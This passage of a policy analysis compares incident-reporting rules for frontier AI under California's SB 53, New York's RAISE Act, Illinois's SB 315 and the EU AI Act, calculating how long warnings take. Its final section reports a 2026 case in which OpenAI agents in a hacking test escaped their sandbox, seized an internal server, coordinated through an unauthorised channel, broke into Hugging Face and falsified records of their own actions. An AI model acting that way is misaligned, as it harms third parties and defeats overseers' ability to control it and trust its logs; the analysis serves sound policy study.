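The report only has to include the few facts listed earlier, such as the date and a short description. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report, but SB 53 does not require one. If an investigation later reveals how a model got past a security system, the developer can legally keep that information private.

Cal OES must review every report from a frontier developer, though SB 53 sets no deadline for the review. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES may choose whether to review their reports. Reports from the public could shorten the detection delay, because the victim of an attack may notice it before the model's developer does. But nothing in SB 53 makes such a report start the developer's 15-day reporting period.

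Cal OES or the Attorney General may then pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but neither is required to. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list of permitted recipients does not include hospitals, power companies, rival developers or other states.

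California already has one possible route for passing warnings to local defenders. Cal OES links to its reporting portal from a web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center also pays for the state's public bodies to join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network for sharing information about cyber threats. SB 53 does not connect incident reports with this network. Cal OES might be able to write a general warning without handing over the report, but the law does not require it to.

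SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public cannot request them. The Legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is a serious concern when a report describes a working method of attack. However, the exemption also means that defenders outside government learn of an incident only if the developer or an official decides to tell them.

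California might not receive some information at all. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's, and a developer that declares that it intends to follow the federal rule then complies with SB 53 by doing so. The federal rule need not require any report to California. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

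The Institute for Law & AI notes that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make a developer change its behaviour after receiving a report, and recommends that the office acquire the specialist expertise to assess incidents. The institute also notes that employees are protected if they tell the authorities about a missed deadline. A developer that hides an incident therefore risks exposure by its own staff as well as a fine.

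### How long an incident can wait for the yearly summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the report as due every 1 January from 2027 to 2038.

The summary covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous one. The wait from discovery to the summary therefore has three parts: up to 15 days for the developer to file, V days for Cal OES to finish its review, and up to 365 days until the next summary is due. If the review takes no time at all, the longest wait in an ordinary year is:

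**15 + 0 + 365 = 380 days**

A developer that discovers an incident on 17 December 2026 has until 1 January 2027 to report it. If it reports on that last day and Cal OES reviews the report that afternoon, just after completing its first summary, the incident will not be covered until the summary due on 1 January 2028, 380 days after its discovery. A leap day can make this 381 days.

SB 53 does not limit V, so the wait can exceed 380 days. A 60-day review could extend it to 440 days, and an incident still under review could be left out of several summaries in a row. With the 45-day detection delay used earlier added to the 380 days, the incident would first appear in the public record 425 days after it happened, even with an instant review.

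The 380-day wait is about three times the four-month lag, nearly twice the seven-month lag, and longer than the ten-month lag measured on private benchmarks.

Most incidents would have a shorter wait. Suppose incidents are spread evenly through the year, each occurs and is discovered on the day a closed model is released, the developer takes the full 15 days to report, and Cal OES reviews every report immediately. The average wait for a summary would then be about 198 days. If open-weight models lag closed models by four months, 29% of incidents would appear in a summary before an open-weight model caught up, compared with 54% if the lag is seven months. Any delay in detection or review would lower both shares.

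Even an early summary might be little use to defenders. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, trade secrets or a developer's cybersecurity. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may also have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. The annual summary could help legislators decide whether the law needs changing, but it cannot serve as an alert.

### Quarterly summaries of internal use

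Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. This summary is the only regular filing under SB 53 that can reach the state before a model's release. The public transparency report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others.

A developer can replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing Cal OES in writing, without needing its agreement.

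Because developers file summaries quarterly, some summaries will arrive before the release and others after it. If a developer files every 91 days and completes an assessment 60 days before a release, at a random point in the quarter, the chance that the summary arrives before the release is 60 in 91, or about two in three. If the developer completes the assessment only 30 days before the release, the chance falls to about one in three.

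The assessments may well exist that early. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". A developer that follows this requirement should know something about a dangerous model's risks before most of its staff begin to use it.

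A summary could allow more time for preparation than an incident report because it does not depend on an incident occurring and being discovered. It could reach the state months before an incident report about the same model.

Cal OES has no clear authority to share these summaries with, for example, a federal agency that tests AI models, though SB 53 does not expressly forbid it. The provision that lets Cal OES transmit incident reports to other bodies does not list the summaries. A separate provision restricts access to reports about internal use to personnel "with a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

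According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the law would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use. As a compromise, the final law gives the state early information that it might not otherwise have had, but keeps it confidential from most of the people who could act on it.

### New York's RAISE Act

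The final version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law, and the same compute and revenue thresholds. The main change is the reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes as a marked departure from California's.

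A frontier developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it has. Reasonable belief will usually come first. The text joins the two starting points with "or" and does not add "whichever is earlier", so a developer might argue that it can wait for a formal determination. A court might well reject that reading, because it would make the reference to reasonable belief almost pointless.

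In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", a wider group than California's list that apparently includes other states. It may also share summaries of risk from internal use, so New York's law avoids the uncertainty in SB 53. A developer also needs the office's agreement to replace the three-month schedule.

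Like California, New York exempts the reports from public records requests. Its yearly summaries begin on 1 January 2028. If a developer files at the 72-hour deadline and the office reviews the report immediately, the longest wait for a summary in an ordinary year is 368 days, compared with 380 in California. The shorter deadline therefore makes very little difference to a reader who depends on the summaries.

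The office can make rules to implement the act, a power that could matter more than the 12 days saved. It may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident, and could conceivably ask a developer to explain which capability an incident revealed. In California, the only incident-reporting regulations that SB 53 expressly authorises Cal OES to adopt are those designating federal rules as substitutes. New York also allows such substitutes, but developers that use them must send the state copies of their federal incident reports at the same time as they file them.

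### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois adopted the same definition of an incident in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, he presented it as a response to the lack of federal legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported.

SB 315 requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The period cannot start from a formal determination instead, so the deadline is the clearest of the three. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Either may pass the report to the General Assembly, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies.

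The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The section on incident reports has no later starting date. The first yearly summary is not due until 1 January 2029, so an incident that a developer reports in the law's first week might not appear in a summary for almost two years.

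The audits could indirectly help with detection. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. The audit does not have to cover the separate section on incident reports. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so an auditor could find that a company was not looking for them properly.

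### How the three clocks compare

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table lists the provisions that affect the timing and reach of a report.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
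| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
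| First yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose an employee notices strange activity on day 0. By day 5 the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on day 25 an investigation confirms it. Illinois would require a report by day 8. New York would too, unless the developer could wait until it had determined that an incident occurred, which would move the deadline to day 28. In California the report would be due on day 20 if discovery means reasonable belief, and on day 40 if it means confirmation.

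The statutory deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours differ by 12 days, or about a tenth of a four-month lag. But in this example the gap between Illinois and California could reach 32 days, about a quarter of the lag.

If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, the law still sets no limit on how long detection can take. It penalises a developer that has evidence and delays reporting it, but a developer that never examines its records may not learn the facts that would start the deadline.

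From January 2027, the shorter deadlines will probably also matter for incidents covered by Californian law. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers operate the most advanced models in all three states. Developers would then have to report an incident with a widely used model to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, even if California allowed more time. New York could forward its report to California, but Illinois's list of recipients includes only the federal government and not other states.

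### Whether the thresholds cover open-weight developers

Most open-weight models that catch up with closed ones appear to fall outside all three laws, because the reporting duty depends on a training-compute threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, used about a tenth of the threshold.

Larger models have come out since, but their developers have not published enough for a firm estimate. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses the same proportion of them for each token as GLM-5.2, and was trained on as much text as GLM-5, its initial training would have taken about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Both assumptions could be wrong, and later training also counts towards the total, so Kimi K3 might be closer to the threshold.

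A company has to report incidents only if it has trained a frontier model, whatever its revenue. Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold, but that alone does not bring Ergo under the reporting rules. A start-up that crossed the compute threshold would have to report incidents however little it earned, although none of the three laws would fine it for failing to do so.

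The reporting duty also applies to each model separately. OpenAI is a frontier developer because of its closed models, but training its open-weight gpt-oss-120b took only about a twentieth of the threshold amount of compute. OpenAI would therefore have to report a critical safety incident involving a closed frontier model, but not the same event involving gpt-oss-120b.

People who modify an open-weight model seem to be outside the laws too. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as the person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. Someone who downloads a very large model and spends a few hours removing its safeguards has not used 10^26 operations, even if the original developer did.

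The laws are also harder to apply to developers abroad, including the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to Californian developers and may therefore apply outside the state. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A foreign open-weight model running on a computer in Manhattan could arguably meet that condition, but it would also have to exceed the compute threshold. Even if the law applied, collecting a penalty from a company with no American business could be difficult.

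For models below the threshold, California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report critical safety incidents. New York's act has no such provision. The state laws can therefore produce a warning when a closed model causes an incident, but they do not require anyone to report that an open-weight model has reached the same capability. Officials have to rely on public tests to learn how much of the lag remains.

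California's legislators knowingly left these models out. In SB 53's opening findings, they said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Earlier versions of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold, but legislators removed that coverage in the September 2025 amendments.

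By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It can only advise the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's coverage by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

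Any new definition will have drawbacks. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that one that is too broad would place unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. A compute threshold gives developers good advance notice because they plan a training run before starting it. A threshold based on tested capability would cover an open-weight model that had caught up using far less compute, but its developer might not know the law applied until training was over.

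## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and requires reports "without undue delay", for which a voluntary code of practice also sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Warnings relevant to open-weight models would nearly always come under Article 55, because misusing a general-purpose model does not make it a high-risk system.

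### Article 73: high-risk systems

Article 73 applies to providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. Its trigger is a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction of the system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
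- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss does not count, because the harm must actually have happened.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, generally gives the provider 15 days to report an incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states). The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products are safe and lawful, in the country where the incident occurred.

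These periods run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. It must inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, which the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets as within 24 hours. Article 73 does not explain when the deployer's awareness counts, but the draft suggests that it does when the deployer gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours and takes over the provider's duties. The deadline for informing the provider limits one part of the detection delay, the time between the deployer noticing an incident and the provider hearing about it. It does not help with incidents that neither of them notices.

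A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. The 15-day deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a slow investigation into the cause should not extend it. But an event is a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a provider that knows of an injury but does not yet suspect its software could argue that it is not aware of a serious incident. Taylor Wessing reads the deadline as requiring both awareness and at least a likely causal link, which allows for this argument.

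The draft treats an incident or malfunction as a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

A provider that does not have all the facts can send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. This is particularly useful for the two-day limit, because finding out whether a disruption is irreversible may take longer. The draft's examples of irreversible damage include the loss of patient records that nobody can reliably restore. A provider that is still unsure after two days should send an initial report. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report.

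The two-day limit may apply less often than it seems, because operators of essential services already have to report disruptions under other EU laws. The draft concludes that incidents with AI safety components in electricity, water or road traffic systems therefore need a report under Article 73 only if they breach fundamental rights. One of those other laws, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. These reports reach people who defend computer networks, but the operator that files them may not know that an AI model was involved.

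Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission announced a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### When Article 73 takes effect in practice

Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers will probably not have to file any reports under it until 2 December 2027, because a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in July 2026.

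The Omnibus postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement is limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73, which requires incident reporting, is in Chapter IX, so its date was not postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026, and describes the Omnibus as bringing the duty forward for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

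This date is largely theoretical because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, belongs to the postponed part of Chapter III. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, Article 6 applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover.

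Under Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool on sale today could therefore stay outside Article 73 for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Digital Policy Alert's listing shows that another reading is possible, and a court could adopt it.

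The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These reports will no longer have to go through a national authority first.

### Article 55 and the code's deadlines

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of models released before 2 August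 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets the specific deadlines in its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

| Event | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
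| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is the most relevant. Five days is 4% of a four-month lag and 2% of a seven-month one. The code allows developers to miss its deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

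The first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response and any recommendations it has for the AI Office. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A slow repair therefore postpones the final report.

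Defenders most need the root cause analysis, which describes the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed, but it may arrive late. The first report does not have to include it. The developer adds it to later updates as it becomes available, and the final report must contain it. Even so, the EU asks for more than California, where a developer does not have to follow up its short description of the event.

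The code also requires signatories to look for signs of serious incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents. A victim's account in a newspaper could alert a developer whose own monitoring had missed the attack. But the code sets no deadline for detecting an incident.

It is less clear which cybersecurity breaches qualify. The code treats weight theft as a serious breach whether or not anyone is hurt, whereas the American state laws count it only if it leads to death or injury. However, the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident do not include a cybersecurity breach, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. The draft guidance adds that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, and that the Commission's other guidelines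 apply the term to models. If thieves had copied a model's weights but not yet used them, a developer could argue that no serious incident had occurred.

This uncertainty has already affected some cases. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, OpenAI submitted a report that it may not have been required to make. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the intrusion into Hugging Face reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

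A developer has to report data on near misses only as part of a serious incident report, and only when the near misses seem connected to that incident. The developer must also reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

### Signatories and enforcement

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules. Meta declined to sign, and none of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models was on the list.

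Companies that have not signed the code must still comply with Article 55, but they can demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They must report incidents "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. The AI Office might use the code's deadlines to judge undue delay, but it would have to justify applying them to a company that never accepted them. Even for signatories, following the code does not prove compliance with the Act.

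In November 2025, researchers at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. The companies may have had internal procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans for AI safety incidents.

The Commission could not enforce Article 55 during its first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models, order recalls and fine providers. Just before those powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

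So far the Commission appears to have used its power to ask questions. In September 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office still knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face intrusion and another from the same summer, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act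 covers these incidents at all. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Virkkunen disclosed the requests almost three months after the Hugging Face intrusion, about three quarters of the way through a four-month lag. The AI Office may have sent them some weeks earlier, but it still lacked information it considered necessary.

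### From the report to a warning

Article 73 sets deadlines for both providers and authorities. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures, such as ordering the provider to withdraw the product, within seven days of receiving a report. National authorities must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not they have acted.

In the ordinary case, 22 days can therefore pass between awareness of an incident and official action, with 15 for the report and 7 for the authority. That is 18% of a four-month lag and 10% of a seven-month one. After a two-day report, the total is nine days, or 7% and 4% of those lags. But the seven-day rule concerns the AI system that caused the harm, so an authority could comply by ordering a recall without warning anyone that other models might soon cause the same harm.

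Article 55 has no equivalent deadline. Reports go directly to the AI Office, which saves a step. But neither the Act nor the code requires the Office to warn potential targets by a given date, so S in the earlier formula has no upper limit.

The AI Office may at least share what it learns. Article 78 protects trade secrets and other confidential information but doesn't affect the authorities' rights and duties to spread warnings. It also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality agreement. The Office could therefore send a general alert to hospitals or a confidential message to an American agency. The draft guidance contains almost nothing on how this might work. Its section on the Commission's role is a single unfinished line that mentions an alert system.

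The AI Office may also know about a dangerous capability before any incident occurs. A signatory must send the office a model report, with an assessment of systemic risks, before releasing a model in the EU. The signatory must also estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. An alert based on these documents could give defenders the whole open-weight lag to prepare, or longer.

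### A worked example: a cyberattack on hospitals

Suppose a company that has signed the code releases a closed model with systemic risk on 1 February 2027. On 1 March a criminal uses the model to attack the network of a large hospital group, which notices the same day. The group has to postpone operations, and one patient suffers serious harm as a result. On 15 April the company discovers that the criminal used its model. It completes its corrective measures on 30 June.

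Article 55 applies, but Article 73 does not, because the model is not a high-risk system. The harm to the patient makes the event a serious incident, which the code would allow 15 days to report. But the code allows only five days for a serious cyberattack, so the company should plan for the shorter deadline.

| Date in 2027 | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 0 | The company releases the closed model |
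| 1 March | 28 | The criminal attacks |
| 2 March | 29 | The hospital group's early warning is due under NIS2 |
| 4 April | 62 | The hospital group's final NIS2 report is due |
| 15 April | 73 | The company discovers its model's involvement |
| 20 April | 78 | The company's first report is due |
| 18 May | 106 | Its first update is due |
| 3 June | 122 | An open-weight model catches up, if the lag is four months |
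| 15 June | 134 | The second update is due |
| 30 June | 149 | The company resolves the incident |
| 29 August | 209 | Its final report is due |
| 2 September | 213 | An open-weight model catches up, if the lag is seven months |

If the AI Office passed on the warning immediately, defenders would have 44 days to prepare under a four-month lag, or 135 days under a seven-month lag. The detection delay accounts for 45 of the 50 days between the attack and the first report.

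The final report is less useful as a warning because it is due 87 days after an open-weight model catches up in the four-month case, and only four days before one does in the seven-month case. The AI Office might learn from the May update how the criminal got past the model's safeguards, if the company has worked that out by then.

The hospital group's final report is due 11 days before the company discovers that its model was involved. National cybersecurity officials would therefore have a full account of the attack weeks before the AI Office heard about it, though that account might not mention AI. The company might have found out sooner if the hospital group had recognised signs of an AI model and the officials had asked the main developers to check their records.

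If the attack in this example had irreversibly destroyed patient records and seriously disrupted the hospitals, the first report would be due within two days, by 17 April. If nobody had suffered serious harm, the company might dispute that it owed a report at all. A company that had not signed the code would have no fixed deadline for any report.

### The exemption from the security commitment

Commitment 6 of the code requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. In the version reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download, so the rule's scope depends directly on how far capabilities have spread. Protecting an exempt model closely would achieve little, because a thief could download a better one for free.

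Under the exemption, a developer no longer has to protect a closed model's weights roughly once an open-weight model catches up. If capability were judged by the ECI, for example, OpenAI would have had to protect GPT-5's weights under the code for a little over eight months, until Kimi K2.6 overtook it.

The code does not specify how to compare two models. Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5 was smaller than the uncertainty in its score, so it may not have been real. A closed model can also be weaker than an open-weight one overall but better at something dangerous. Signatories have agreed to interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. This supports a strict reading, under which a model is exempt only if a downloadable model is better at everything that makes it dangerous.

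The exemption covers security but not incident reporting. A signatory still has to report serious incidents involving an older model that open-weight models have surpassed, even though the report can no longer give anyone time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. The reporting deadlines also do not get shorter when an open-weight model is about to catch up.

### Whether the Act covers the open-weight models that catch up

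The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, but many of the open-weight models that caught up by spring 2026 still appear to fall below the EU threshold. On the estimates given earlier, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 used about half to two thirds of that amount. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the threshold, but outside estimates are not precise enough to show whether the model was actually under it.

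Newer models are more likely to exceed it. The earlier rough calculation puts Kimi K3 at two and a half times the threshold. GLM-5.2 would exceed it if Z.ai had trained the model on about 42 trillion tokens, one and a half times as much text as it used for GLM-5:

**10^25 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^9) ≈ 42 × 10^12 tokens**

Later training counts too, so the initial run could have been smaller. The Act's threshold is therefore close to the size of leading open-weight models.

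The Act relieves developers of free and open-source models of some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when it falls below the compute threshold, so the rules can cover a developer that has caught up using unusually little computing power.

However, the Act's wording gives open-weight developers an argument against inclusion. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is six months behind can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that it does not match the most advanced models. Yet it might match the closed model that caused an incident six months earlier, which is the comparison that matters to defenders.

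Chinese rules require the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to report unlawful AI-generated content and certain misuse to the Chinese authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. These rules concern control of information and were not written for catastrophic risks. Z.ai told the institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Doing so would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

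Even where Article 55 applies, an open-weight developer may never become aware of an incident. Z.ai, for example, receives no logs when a criminal runs GLM-5.2 on a rented machine. It would have to learn of its model's involvement from the police, the press or a victim, and the code's deadlines would not start until it did.

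## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California's emergency services office concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. If it had, the due date would have depended mainly on when OpenAI discovered the incident, because the five plausible discovery dates are up to 55 days apart, while the shortest and longest reporting deadlines differ by only 14 days.

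### From the first signs to public disclosure

The table combines OpenAI's technical report of 26 August with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which came out on 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | AI agents in OpenAI's training runs reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
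| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal server |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
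| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security data, flagged it. The company then fixed the vulnerabilities, informed law enforcement and published an account of the attack without knowing which model the attacker had used.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating that attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised from this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now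 we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

The detection delay was nine days, from 11 to 20 July. It could have been much longer if the agents had not also set off an alarm inside OpenAI.

OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine what the models had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

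The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they did not examine how it had handled the incident. The dates when OpenAI's staff first noticed something wrong therefore come largely from the company itself. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

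### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In that exchange, he did not say which part of the definition the incident failed to meet (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

Physical harm was almost certainly the missing element. The loss-of-control category fits the events best, but it requires a death or an injury, and nobody was hurt. The catastrophic-harm category requires far more damage than anyone has attributed to the intrusion.

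Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, described the test for loss of control as the death or serious injury of 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 requires only a single injury.

The deception category requires no injury, but Snow and Bauer-Kahan did not discuss it. The committee's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits it, describing SB 53 as covering only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

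There is some evidence that the category applied. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's measured hacking ability.

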